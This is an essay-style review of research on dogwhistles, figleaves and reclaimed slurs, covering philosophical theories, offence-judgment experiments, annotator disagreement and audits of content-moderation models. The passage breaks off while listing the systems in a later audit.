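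Speakers can find it hard to avoid a phrase that works as a dogwhistle. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues showed people an advertisement in which George W. Bush's campaign accused Democrats of wasteful spending. Racial resentment predicted viewers' choice of candidate more strongly afterwards, even when the pictures were of medical files and the Statue of Liberty. Saul concludes that "government spending" has become a covert dogwhistle. However, the comparison group watched something non-political, so some of the effect may have come from watching any attack on Democrats. When the same script accompanied pictures that contradicted the stereotype, such as Black families during a line about hard work, the link between racial attitudes and the vote disappeared. A speaker who has to discuss the budget can therefore reduce the effect without giving up the phrase.

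Quaranto observes in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* that critics of phrases like "law and order" often infer an intention to send a racist message from the mere use of the phrase. The example of the 1988 reporters shows why that inference is unreliable. It also shows that an honest "I didn't mean it that way" doesn't change the effect on the audience. A model assessing a post should therefore estimate the phrase's likely effect separately from what the author knew.

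### Whether the code is part of the meaning

The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that a coded word's second message becomes part of its meaning, much as Williamson thinks "boche" carries a suggestion of cruelty. On his view, if news reports keep pairing the word "welfare" with pictures of Black people in cities, the word eventually conveys that Black people are lazy, no matter who says it.

Saul replies with the example of a Black speaker who tells a left-wing Black audience that welfare supported the speaker's family while their mother took an engineering degree. Nobody there would hear a slight against Black people. Khoo points out that a speaker can easily cancel the supposed message. "Food stamp programs help many inner city families, most of whom are white" may be false, but it doesn't contradict itself the way "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all" does.

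McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, adds that a person can know what "welfare" means without having heard of the association, but nobody can know what a slur means without knowing that it is derogatory. The case of Antony's neighbour, who used a slur for years without making the connection, casts some doubt on the claim about slurs. The claim about "welfare" seems right, and is enough to count against Stanley's view.

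If these objections succeed, a model can use a dictionary of dogwhistles only to find phrases that need a closer look, not to determine what a phrase means in a given post.

### What hearers already believe

Khoo thinks that code words "are not code for anything". Suppose a politician says that food stamps mostly help people in the inner city. Listeners who already believe that inner cities are mostly poor and Black will conclude, perhaps without noticing, that food stamps mostly help poor Black people. The politician hasn't said this and needn't have thought it. Those listeners can then oppose food stamps for racial reasons while telling other people, and themselves, that they are worried about the cost. On this account, deniability protects the audience as well as the speaker, an idea Khoo takes from Mendelberg.

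The best evidence is a 2007 experiment by Ismail White. White first measured participants' racial prejudice by asking how well words such as "lazy" and "hardworking" described Black and white people. Participants then read an invented news story in which a Democratic congressman defended food stamps, and White varied whether the congressman described the families who needed them as African American, inner-city, poor or simply American. Prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of white participants' opposition only in the "inner-city" version. In that version, the most prejudiced were less than half as supportive as the least prejudiced. They were also more opposed than prejudiced people who had read the words "African American", which makes sense if an openly racial description leaves them without a respectable reason to object.

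The theory has a problem with synonyms. If the effect comes entirely from beliefs about inner cities, any other description of the same places should have the same effect, but McCready says that "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't. Khoo replies that people can believe something about a place under one description and not under another. He borrows the case of Andy, who treats a London street as running east to west when he arrives on foot and north to south when he arrives by train, although he knows it is one street. Similarly, people may picture Black residents when they think of "inner cities" but not when they think of "densely populated urban areas". The reply is fair, but it means the wording matters, and the theory doesn't predict which wordings will have the effect.

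Khoo also admits that the effect may come from an association between words rather than an inference from beliefs. If so, a politician who said "my colleagues like to talk about the 'inner city' to scare voters" should produce the same reaction by mentioning the phrase as others do by using it. Khoo knew of no experiment that had settled whether this happens. The question has some importance for language models that explain dogwhistles, since they would have to repeat the phrases to explain them.

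### What kind of person talks like that

Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, start from the speaker instead. They argue that dogwhistles mainly carry social meaning, the kind of information about a person that hearers get from an accent. McCready sets out the reasoning as an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{message}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \times P(\text{message} \mid \text{persona})$$

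A persona is a kind of person that the speaker might be, or might want to appear to be. Hearers start with some idea of how likely each persona is, then consider how often that kind of person says that kind of thing. A dogwhistle works because hearers differ in what they believe about how often each persona uses the phrase. Someone who grew up in an evangelical church knows who talks about "wonder-working power", but most other people don't.

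McCready distinguishes two types of dogwhistle. An identifying dogwhistle only shows who the speaker is, as Bush's phrase arguably did. An enriching dogwhistle also changes what hearers take the sentence to say. In 2014 Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, blamed a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities" for men not working. On this account, some listeners first recognised what sort of politician was talking, and then took "inner cities" to mean "African American neighborhoods".

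A speaker chooses words by adding up the reactions of the whole audience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a politician has 100 listeners, and that half like evangelicals while the other half dislike them twice as strongly. Saying "I'm an evangelical" gains 50 points and loses 100. Using a phrase from a hymn that the friendly half knows gains the same 50 points and loses none, as long as the hostile half doesn't recognize it. If they do, the politician again has a net loss.

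Hearers can easily misjudge a speaker's views, as one of McCready's examples shows. In 2016 Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, complained online about regulators with ties to "big pharma", and people across the internet accused her of opposing vaccines, although she had said that vaccines work. McCready treats the phrase as identifying her with opponents of vaccination. But McCready's own model rules out only a speaker who favours both vaccines and corporations. It allows for one who favours vaccines and dislikes corporations, so the phrase did not justify the accusation.

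Khoo and McCready agree that the hostile message isn't in the word's meaning, and Khoo allows that some inferences start from beliefs about the word itself, such as who says "wonder-working power". They disagree about phrases like "inner city". McCready thinks the racial reading is very difficult to get without first recognising the speaker's persona, while Khoo thinks the speaker hardly matters. White's experiment supports Khoo's view of these phrases, because prejudice still affected people's responses when the man who said "inner city" was a Democrat defending food stamps, who didn't present a racist persona. McCready's signalling account fits better for phrases that mark membership of a group, like "wonder-working power", which comes from a hymn.

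### Why speakers want deniability

Saul reports Camp's general account of hints like these. On this account, a speaker who insinuates something conveys it and intends the hearer to recognize that intention, but doesn't put it on the record and so doesn't have to admit to it. Camp counts Bush's remarks about *Dred Scott* as a clear case. The account can't cover covert dogwhistles, because those stop working when hearers recognize the speaker's intention.

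In *The Logic of Indirect Speech*, Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee (2008) ask why people risk being misunderstood when they could speak plainly. They imagine a driver stopped for speeding. If the driver openly offers a bribe, a corrupt officer will accept it and an honest one will make an arrest. A vague remark about settling the matter on the spot also works with a corrupt officer, but an honest one will only write the ticket, because the officer can't prove that the remark was a bribe. A politician who uses dogwhistles has a similar problem, except that tolerant and intolerant people are all listening at once.

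Some theories of deniable speech also explain why people use hints that everyone sees through. If someone invites a date upstairs to look at some etchings and the date declines, both may know that the invitation was sexual. But neither can be sure the other knows that they know, so they can carry on as friends.

Deniability is awkward for critics who accuse a speaker of a hidden meaning. Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman, said that "inner city" and "culture" were code for what Ryan "really" meant, "black". Ryan answered that the remark had nothing to do with race and began talking about rural poverty. Khoo suggests that Lee should instead have said that, because of a common stereotype, almost everyone would take the remark to be about Black neighbourhoods, whatever Ryan intended. Ryan could still have disputed that, but the argument would then have been about how people hear the phrase,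 which one can investigate.

### Figleaves

Some speakers say something hostile openly but add a cover for it, which Saul calls a figleaf in the book *Dogwhistles and Figleaves*. A figleaf makes people more willing to accept a message that they could easily recognise as unacceptable. "Just asking questions" is a typical figleaf for a conspiracy theory. The first clause of "I've got nothing against Germans, but you can't trust a boche" would be another sort of figleaf.

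Saul thinks that people who disapprove of racism usually become uncomfortable when someone makes an openly racist remark, and distance themselves from it even if they say nothing. A figleaf gives them a reason not to distance themselves. If figleaves work often enough, people may come to accept such remarks without them.

A model can easily mistake a figleaf such as "I'm not prejudiced" for evidence of good intentions. Anyone can write that disclaimer, and a person who has just insulted Germans has more reason than most to do so. However, people who say they are just asking a question often are. A sensible check is to remove the disclaimer and read what remains. "You can't trust a boche" is still an insult without one, whereas someone who writes "Why does 'cosmopolitan' sometimes mean 'Jewish'?" is still asking a question.

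### How likely is it that a phrase is coded?

A judge who knows nothing about an author can apply McCready's formula by assuming some numbers. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 1% of authors use a certain code, and 20% of those authors use a particular phrase in a given month, always in its coded sense. Of all other authors, 1% use the phrase that month, in its ordinary sense. Suppose also that another cue, perhaps a second phrase from the same code, appears in half of the coded posts and 5% of the ordinary ones, so it is ten times as likely in a coded post.

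| Out of 10,000 authors | All | Use the phrase | Also show the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the code | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Don't use the code | 9,900 | 99 | about 5 |
| Share who use the code | 1% | about 17% | about 67% |

People who use the code are twenty times as likely to write the phrase as people who don't, but five out of six people who write it don't use the code, because non-users are far more common. When the author also shows the cue, a coded use is more likely than not, though a third of these authors are still non-users.

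The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for most phrases. If 5% of ordinary authors use the phrase instead of 1%, the chance of a coded use drops from 17% to about 4%. If the ordinary rate stays at 1% but 10% of a forum's authors use the code, the chance rises to about 69% without any further cue. The 67% estimate also requires the cue to be separate evidence. If people who write the phrase in its ordinary sense tend to write the second phrase too, because both come from the same news story, the cue isn't ten times likelier from people using the code, and the estimate is wrong.

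*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes dogwhistles in terms of sensitivity and specificity, which in medicine measure how reliably a test identifies sick people as sick and healthy people as healthy, and sketches a life cycle for them. The invented numbers can illustrate how such a cycle might go. When reporters and other innocent people pick up a phrase and ordinary use doubles to 2%, the chance that any one user means it in code falls to about 9%, even though more people hear it. If the code later becomes notorious and ordinary use falls to 0.1%, that chance rises to 67% based on the phrase alone, and anyone who still uses it has little deniability left.

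A denial barely changes the probability that a speaker meant a phrase as code, because speakers will say they meant nothing by it either way. A detailed explanation, such as that the speaker was quoting the title of a report, is more useful because it is harder to make up.

### Guilt by association

Quillette's *Whistling in the Dark* (2023) calls the hunt for dogwhistles "a desperate rearguard strategy to maintain a moral high ground". Even readers who reject that view of critics' motives may worry about the method. A teacher who writes about inner-city schools comes under suspicion only because racists also use the phrase "inner city".

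This seems a fair complaint about many actual accusations. It is less convincing against the calculation, which puts the probability of guilt at 17%, so the teacher is probably innocent. Critics who go straight from the phrase to a racist intention are ignoring the other 99 people in the table. Avoiding numbers wouldn't protect the teacher either, since readers who know the code will be suspicious anyway and have no particular reason to keep their estimate as low as 17%.

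The objection that using contextual cues means judging people by association is stronger for some cues than others. A second coded phrase is something the author chose to write. The author's home town, or the people their friends spend time with, might predict coded use just as well, but counting either would be judging the author by association. A judge can refuse to use such evidence and accept that some estimates will be less accurate.

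Even with good cues, a 67% probability that an author is using the code doesn't justify calling that author a bigot, because the third of such authors who aren't using it would be assigned the same probability. It may justify a milder response, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Khoo's advice to Lee is useful here, because a model can write "some readers will take this phrase to mean Jews" at almost any probability. That sentence is about the phrase, so it is true whether or not the author knew of the coded meaning.

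## Experiments and surveys on how people judge offence

Researchers can test claims about how readers will take a phrase, but philosophers have mostly relied on their own sense of which sentences offend. When Carrus and Panzeri asked in *Slurs and Negation* (2016) whether slurs stay offensive in questions, negations and reports, they knew of no earlier experiment on this.

### Slurs in questions, negations and reports

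Carrus and Panzeri asked 132 Italian undergraduates to rate eight slurs and eight ordinary insults, such as "idiot", from 1 ("not at all offensive") to 7 ("extremely offensive"). The students then imagined overhearing strangers and rated how offensive each speaker had been. The strangers' sentences took these forms, with "boche" standing in for the Italian slurs: "Is Leo a boche?", "If Leo is a boche, he knows the answer", "Gianni said that Leo is a boche" and "Leo is not a boche".

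| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Slurs | Ordinary insults |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| In a question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| In an "if" clause | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| In a report | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| Negated | 3.05 | 2.19 |

Slurs were almost as offensive in questions and "if" clauses as they were alone, as most theories predict. But ordinary insults also remained offensive there, and nobody thinks that "Is Leo an idiot?" derogates a group. The students were rating how offensive the speaker was, and a rude question about Leo is offensive whether or not it derogates Germans. The ratings are therefore compatible with the view that slurs still derogate a group when used in questions, but they don't establish it.

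Theorists mostly agree that "Leo is not a boche" insults Germans, so Carrus and Panzeri were surprised that the students found its speaker only slightly offensive. Perhaps the students took the sentence to be rejecting the word, as in "Leo's not a boche, he's German". To check, Carrus and Panzeri gave 100 other students negated sentences to continue. A third of the continuations after slurs objected to the word or corrected it, and the rest mostly denied that the person belonged to the group. Such objections and corrections were most common after the slurs for Chinese people (49%) and gay men (47%), and made up 23% of continuations after the slur for Germans.

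This explains at most part of the drop. Ordinary insults lost even more of their offensiveness when negated, and Carrus and Panzeri say they have no principled explanation for that. Perhaps hearers give the speaker credit for defending Leo. Whatever the reason, a judge shouldn't assume that "He is not a boche" will offend most hearers just because it offends theorists.

*How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) included a plain statement such as "Leo is a boche", which the experiment described above did not. It reports online studies in Italian that the researchers had first presented in *That's what he said* (2018). Participants, again using a scale from 1 to 7, rated slurs as more offensive than ordinary insults when each word stood alone, but rated "Peter is a jerk" as more offensive than the same sentence with a slur. The researchers suggest that a slur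 in a sentence also indicates which group Peter belongs to, while "jerk" only insults him. No theory had predicted this result, so the explanation needs a separate test.

Both teams found that reporting a slur makes it less offensive but not harmless. This counts against Anderson and Lepore's old view that slurs offend because people have prohibited them, since a reporter breaks the prohibition just as much as the original speaker. It also fits poorly with Schlenker's prediction that hearers attribute the contempt either to the reporter or to the person reported. The linguist Alessandro Capone's view, that both are responsible but the reporter less so, fits better. However, an average can hide an either-or pattern, since it would also fall in the middle if half the raters blamed the reporter fully and the other half didn't blame the reporter at all. A questionnaire study, *Words in Motion.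 Slurs in Indirect Report*, concluded that no single theory settles who is responsible.

Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024), in *Slurs in quarantine*, compared sentences like "She said: 'He is a boche'" with sentences like "She said that he is a boche". Participants found the version without quotation marks more offensive when it contained a slur, but not when it contained an ordinary insult. The researchers hypothesise that speakers use quotation marks to dissociate themselves from a slur. A model that has to report someone's use of a slur can probably reduce the offence by quoting the exact words, but it can't remove it.

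### What hearers infer from an avoided word

Speakers who want to avoid offence often leave a word out, and hearers notice the omission. Gates, Veuthey and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Tiptoeing around it*, using an invented taboo. They told participants about a parallel world in which some people are blue, green or orange and calling someone a "blue person" is potentially offensive (for half the participants, the offensive word was "green" instead). Participants then saw pictures of two or three people and guessed which one a speaker meant.

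One picture showed an orange person and a blue person, and the speaker said only "the person". The phrase fit both equally well, but 86% of participants chose the blue one. When neither person had the taboo colour, participants split evenly.

The researchers explain this with a model of a speaker who wants to be both clear and polite. Leaving out a small penalty for long phrases, the value of a phrase to the speaker is

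$$U = \beta_{\text{info}} \cdot \ln P(\text{listener picks the right person}) + \beta_{\text{social}} \cdot V$$

where V is 0 if the phrase contains the taboo word and 1 if it doesn't, and the two β weights represent how much the speaker cares about clarity and politeness. A speaker who means the orange person can say "the orange person" and be both clear and polite. A speaker who means the blue person has to give up one or the other. Hearers who understand this can work backwards from a vague phrase to the blue person. Across 35 scenes and 42 participants, the model accounted for roughly 86% to 96% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 27% to 60% for a version without the politeness term.

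In a second experiment, 45 other participants judged which of two phrases was more offensive. As expected, they chose phrases with the taboo word. They also found any mention of colour slightly offensive, so the taboo had spread to the whole topic. Saying just "the person", with no description, seemed slightly offensive too.

These participants knew which word was taboo, and the speakers had no hostile motives, so the experiment shows only that avoidance can convey whom a speaker means. It helps explain Antony's example of a friend who reports that someone called you "a you-know-what". It also suggests that when a model writes its own text, a vague phrase like "people of a certain background" won't hide the group and may make naming it seem shameful.

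### Judging the speaker

In *Ambiguity Under Scrutiny*, Korman, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how people judge a remark that could be either prejudice or an honest mistake. They recruited 457 participants online, and each read one short story. In one story, a female surgeon enters a hospital room in a white coat and the patient asks, "When will the doctor be here?" In a second version, she has come straight from a run in sweaty exercise clothes, which gives the patient an innocent reason for the mistake. In a third, the surgeon is a man. The other five sets of stories were mostly about race.

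Participants rated how offended the hearer was, how far the speaker had intended to offend, and how much blame the speaker deserved, each from 0 to 6. When the story included no excuse, blame averaged 4.51, although intent averaged only 2.79, just below the middle of the scale. With the excuse, blame fell to 3.05, about the same as when the hearer wasn't from a minority or, in Samantha's case, a woman (2.97). But participants still expected the minority hearer to be more offended (3.42 against 2.78 on average).

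People can think that a remark will hurt someone more without blaming the speaker more, and they can blame a speaker even when they doubt the speaker meant any harm. In a second experiment, participants judged remarks with no stated motive much as they judged remarks from speakers described as prejudiced or ignorant. The researchers conclude that observers suspect a lasting prejudice behind the mistake. If so, human readers don't treat a missing motive as neutral, and a model that learns from their ratings will probably judge such remarks the same way.

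The speaker's relationship to the listener also matters. *Perceptions of Racial Slurs Used by Black Individuals Toward White Individuals* covers two studies, one with White participants and one with Black participants, of a Black speaker using the n-word toward a White person. ZME Science (2020) reports that participants tended to find slurs between friends less offensive than slurs between strangers. It also reports that they tended to find the n-word less derogatory in this setting than "asshole", but thought "buddy" was friendlier.

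Knowing that a slur is being reclaimed may not stop it from hurting. In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), Dominik Puchała, Michał Bilewicz and Aleksandra Świderska played recordings containing an anti-gay slur to Polish adults who thought they were testing audio software. The researchers told some listeners that the recordings came from a pride parade and others that they came from an unspecified public gathering (Petrova, 2026, *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*). The 181 gay participants' moods fell by similar amounts in both cases, and facial-analysis software detected similar levels of negative emotion.

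In two other experiments, with 489 and 242 heterosexual participants, conservatives who had first heard the "pride parade" recordings rated later, openly hostile remarks as less offensive than those who had first heard neutral statements about gay people. Moderates in the first experiment did too, but liberals showed no significant effect. The recordings were of strangers in a country where anti-gay rhetoric is common, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a friend uses the word.

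Hudson, Kurdi and colleagues, in *Implicit Attitudes Evoked by a Singular American Slur*, measured people's automatic associations with the n-word in five studies with 3,226 Black and White Americans. Both groups associated the word with bad things much more strongly than they did terms like "African American". The form ending in "a" had better associations than the form ending in "er", especially among Black participants. According to the preprint, though, even Black Americans who reclaim the word associated the "a" form with bad things more than they did the word "Black". This fits Stojnić and Lepore's idea that bad associations build up around a sound or spelling. But an automatic association isn't a considered judgement, so the result doesn't show that people who use the word fondly are secretly offended by it.

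### Hostility that most people recognise

Ordinary people agree about some cases. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented social media posts each, attacking groups such as women, Muslim immigrants or political opponents. The researchers varied what each post said, how extreme it was, and who had written it. US participants rated "Women are just different from men" very or extremely hateful 2% of the time, and "Women should be killed" 83% of the time. The German figures were 5% and 87%.

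The content and severity of a post mattered more to respondents than the identity of its author, although they were biased towards their own political side. A post such as "Women should be killed" means much the same whoever writes it, so a survey made up of such posts can't show how much identity matters when the words are ambiguous. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies of reclaimed slurs. Respondents often supported deleting posts, but few wanted the author to lose a job, even for extreme hate.

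Ratings of individual posts also depend on who rates them. Chance and colleagues cite several studies on this point. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues examined how raters' beliefs and identities affect toxicity ratings. Zeerak Waseem found that amateurs label more texts as hate speech than experts do, even when both are trained. A third study found that annotators from different countries disagreed substantially, partly because they read sarcasm differently. A common remedy is to recruit annotators from the group that a slur targets, on the assumption that they will know what it means.

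### Insiders who disagree

Chance and colleagues designed *IYKYK* to test that assumption. They collected about 12,000 posts containing the f-word, b-word or n-word, added examples from existing datasets, and chose 100 texts for each slur from those an automatic classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. They recruited annotators through the professional networks Queer in AI, Women in ML and Black in AI. Six people annotated the f-word texts, nine the b-word texts and six the n-word texts. Seven of the 21 also gave interviews.

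Besides answering the two questions about reporting, annotators said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted, and in what context it appeared, such as a quotation or a discussion of the slur. They also said what kind of reclamation it would be if an insider had written it.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

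$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that annotators disagreed more than chance would predict. For example, about 68% of answers on the b-word texts called the slur derogatory, so two answers picked at random would agree about 57% of the time. The alpha of 0.33 implies that two annotators looking at the same text agreed about 71% of the time.

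| Krippendorff's alpha | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom does it target? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| What is the main context? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Report it if an insider wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
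| Overall | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Researchers usually regard 0.80 as high, and all the values here are well below that. The sample left out texts that the classifier had scored in the middle of its range, so it wasn't even designed to contain the most doubtful cases.

The supposed author made a large difference. Annotators wanted to report 24% of n-word texts if an insider had written them and 54% if an outsider had. The figures were 29% and 56% for the f-word, and 41% and 56% for the b-word. Women thus gave other women less leeway with the b-word than Black annotators gave other Black people with the n-word. The 54% figure for outsiders' use of the n-word is lower than might be expected for such a taboo word. Close to half of the answers were against reporting, and the negative alpha means that annotators didn't agree on which texts to report.

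Chance and colleagues trained a program to predict, through a series of questions about each text, whether an annotator would want to report it. The program used the supposed author's group most often, followed by whether the annotator had called the slur derogatory and whether the writer had aimed it at themselves. These counts don't measure how much each feature affected an annotator's judgment. The supposed author mattered most for the f-word and b-word, and derogation mattered more for the n-word.

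A second analysis examined when annotators gave different answers for insiders and outsiders. Their answers differed more often when they thought the slur expressed pride, especially for the f-word. For the n-word, their answers were also about 56 percentage points more likely to differ when the text quoted the word than when it discussed identity. Chance and colleagues say they had too little data for statistical significance, but their table marks many of these effects as significant, so the results are tentative. If the quotation result holds up, it complicates the distinction between use and mention, because readers may want to know who is quoting the n-word even when the text is obviously quoting it.

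The interviews suggest some reasons for the disagreement. One trans interviewee was part of the LGBTQIA+ community but didn't reclaim the f-word because it seemed to belong to gay men who aren't trans. Another said that harm depended on derogatory intent and could come from "any word really". An interviewee who annotated the b-word said that some deadpan lines, apparently about women of colour, "could be nothing or hate speech".

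### Noise or information

Developers usually combine annotators' answers into one label, often by majority vote, on the theory that individual errors will cancel out. Chance and colleagues reject this for reclaimed slurs, arguing that disagreement is a real feature of how communities interpret these words and that moderation systems should treat it as information.

The researchers are probably right about some of the disagreement. The trans interviewee's view wasn't a mistake that more annotators would correct, and a majority vote would override it if the panel had enough gay men. But some of the disagreement looks like ordinary measurement error. The researchers didn't train the annotators and encouraged them to pick an answer even when they were unsure. Some annotators couldn't tell the two kinds of reclamation apart, and one text containing the b-word was about a dog. Missing context explains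 some of the rest. The annotators who disagreed about the "lemonade moment" might have agreed if they had seen the surrounding conversation.

Alpha can't show whether annotators disagree because they hold different views or because they are guessing. Suppose three of six annotators would report every outsider's use of the n-word and the other three would report none. Each annotator is consistent, but every text splits them three to three, and alpha is about −0.2. Random answers would give an alpha of about 0. Chance and colleagues didn't ask the same people again a month later, which would have helped because those with firm views would repeat their answers and those who had guessed often wouldn't.

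A platform still has to decide whether to remove a post, and it may only be able to use a single label. A model talking to a user can instead say that gay readers disagree about a joke and explain why. That is more accurate than calling the joke offensive or harmless, and more useful to someone deciding whether to post it.

However, a model shouldn't quantify the disagreement from a panel this small. If three of six annotators want to report a text, the true share in a larger population of similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The annotators also weren't a random sample. They worked in or near AI research and were comfortable reading slurs for a $45 gift card, and only 21 of the 54 volunteers finished the task. Chance and colleagues don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. A study like this can show that insiders disagree, but not what most Black,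 gay or female readers think of a particular post.

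## Tests of models on reclaimed, quoted and discussed slurs

To count a model's false alarms, researchers need texts that people have judged inoffensive. Members of the group a slur targets often disagree about its reclaimed uses, so a test may mark a model wrong for giving an answer that a minority of them share. A better model can avoid real errors caused by misreading the text, but not those that occur because the text lacks the information needed to judge it.

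### Dialect and group names

Early filters often flagged text because of who seemed to have written it or which group it mentioned. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that surface features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than those of what they called White-aligned English. A filter that learns this association will treat the dialect itself as evidence of hate speech.

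HateCheck, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2021, tests filters separately on skills such as handling negation, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. Perspective API had fewer problems than the freely available models but still struggled with all three. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used about five million queries to test five commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective.

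The false alarm rates depended heavily on the texts. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts in the ToxiGen dataset and 41.1% of those in HateXplain. Words like "gay" and "Jews" contributed most to its mistakes. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech. A program trained on similar data would learn to treat a sentence about gay people as probably hateful. That would usually be correct within the dataset, but wrong for texts where most such sentences are harmless, such as a library catalogue.

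Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 928 false alarms to see what caused them. Reclaimed slurs accounted for no more than 10% of any service's false alarms, and neutral mentions of a group accounted for more than that in most services. The share for reclaimed slurs is low partly because they are rare in the datasets. The two readers thought that between 2% and 13% of each service's supposed false alarms were actually hateful and had been mislabeled.

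### Counterspeech that filters take for hate

Gligorić and colleagues tested models on hateful statements and experts' replies to them. They first asked language models whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. The researchers then asked these models and several older filters whether each text was hate speech.

| System | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate speech missed |
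|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, "insult" score | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

A low false alarm rate means little by itself, as the two Perspective rows show. The "insult" score rarely flagged counterspeech, but it also missed most of the hate. GPT-4 did better than the "identity attack" score on both measures, although the samples were small and GPT-4's 9% has a margin of error of about five points either way.

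Confusing use with mention probably caused some of the false alarms. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of those it had correctly recognised as mentions. Some replies may have been hard to interpret, which would produce both mistakes, but prompts that explained the distinction also reduced the errors. The text usually contains evidence of a mention, so better models should confuse mention with use less often.

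### Telling a model who is speaking

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is told the author's group. The researchers took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, choosing ones that used a slur without apparent hostility. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important". They then filled the blanks with eight terms, from "queer" to words that are still taboo, and called the resulting dataset QueerReclaimLex.

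Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if an insider wrote it and if an outsider did. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful from an insider and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

The researchers tested two toxicity filters, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They gave the language models three kinds of prompt:

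- The plain prompt defined harm and explained what insiders and outsiders were, but didn't say who had written the post.
- The identity prompt added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
- The third prompt also included four worked examples, each with an explanation of how the author's identity affected the verdict.

With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the posts that annotators thought harmful when written by an insider, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were in that category. The identity prompt helped only a little with insiders' posts. Worked examples raised the share of flagged posts in that category from 18% to 31% for GPT-3.5 and from 19% to 40% for Llama 2.

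The most striking result came from 464 posts in which the text itself made clear that the author was an insider, for example by saying "some of us". Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with a score called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. No model scored above 0.24 on these posts with any prompt.

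The low precision sounds worse than it is. The published recall figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, and when harmful posts are this rare, even a fairly low rate of false alarms greatly reduces precision. The figures also imply that Llama 2 wrongly flagged roughly 45% of the harmless posts with the plain prompt, about as many when the prompt stated that the author was an insider, and about 15% when given the worked examples.

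For posts by outsiders, stating the author's identity raised the share of harmful posts that Llama 2 caught from 54% to 80%, and adding worked examples raised it only to 81%. For posts by insiders, Llama 2 became more lenient only after it had seen the examples. Its result on the 464 posts with the plain prompt is still a clear reading failure, since the model could have used the word "us" as a clue.

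These rates would be lower on ordinary posts. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had rated highly toxic, so the test consists of posts that this filter had already misclassified.

A model can also give the speaker's identity too much weight. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that cues to a speaker's ethnicity could change a model's verdict on whether a text was hateful, and that larger models were less affected by these cues. That robustness is desirable when identity should make no difference, as with a death threat, but the verdict on a reclaimed slur should sometimes depend on the speaker.

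### The end of Perspective API

Perspective's developers are retiring the service, which many of these studies used for comparison. Chance and Chang quote its website as saying that the developers are turning to "new challenges". The retirement affects research as well as moderation. Hartmann and colleagues note that academics have used Perspective's scores as a kind of ground truth for how toxic online discussions are.

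Those scores sometimes match annotators' judgments much better when the annotators assume that an outsider wrote the post than when they assume an insider did. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's "identity attack" score for each of their 300 posts with the share of annotators who wanted to report it. Both run from 0 to 1. For posts with the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed an outsider wrote the post and 0.42 when they assumed an insider did. Perspective never scored any of these posts below 0.40. For the f-word, the two gaps were almost the same (0.30 for outsiders and 0.31 for insiders). For the b-word, the gap was slightly smaller for insiders.

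Perspective received only the text, so it gave the same score for both supposed authors and couldn't have matched the annotators' answers for both. But some of its errors had nothing to do with the author. Its score for the post about smoking twenty cigarettes was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if an insider had written it. It also gave a high score to a post that paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname.

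### Eight possible replacements

Chance and Chang's audit asks whether newer systems do any better. It uses the same 300 posts and tests four moderation systems along with the general model related to each:

- OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o
- Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1
- Google's ShieldGemma and Gemma 2
- the Allen Institute's WildGuard and a Llama-based model the audit calls WildChat

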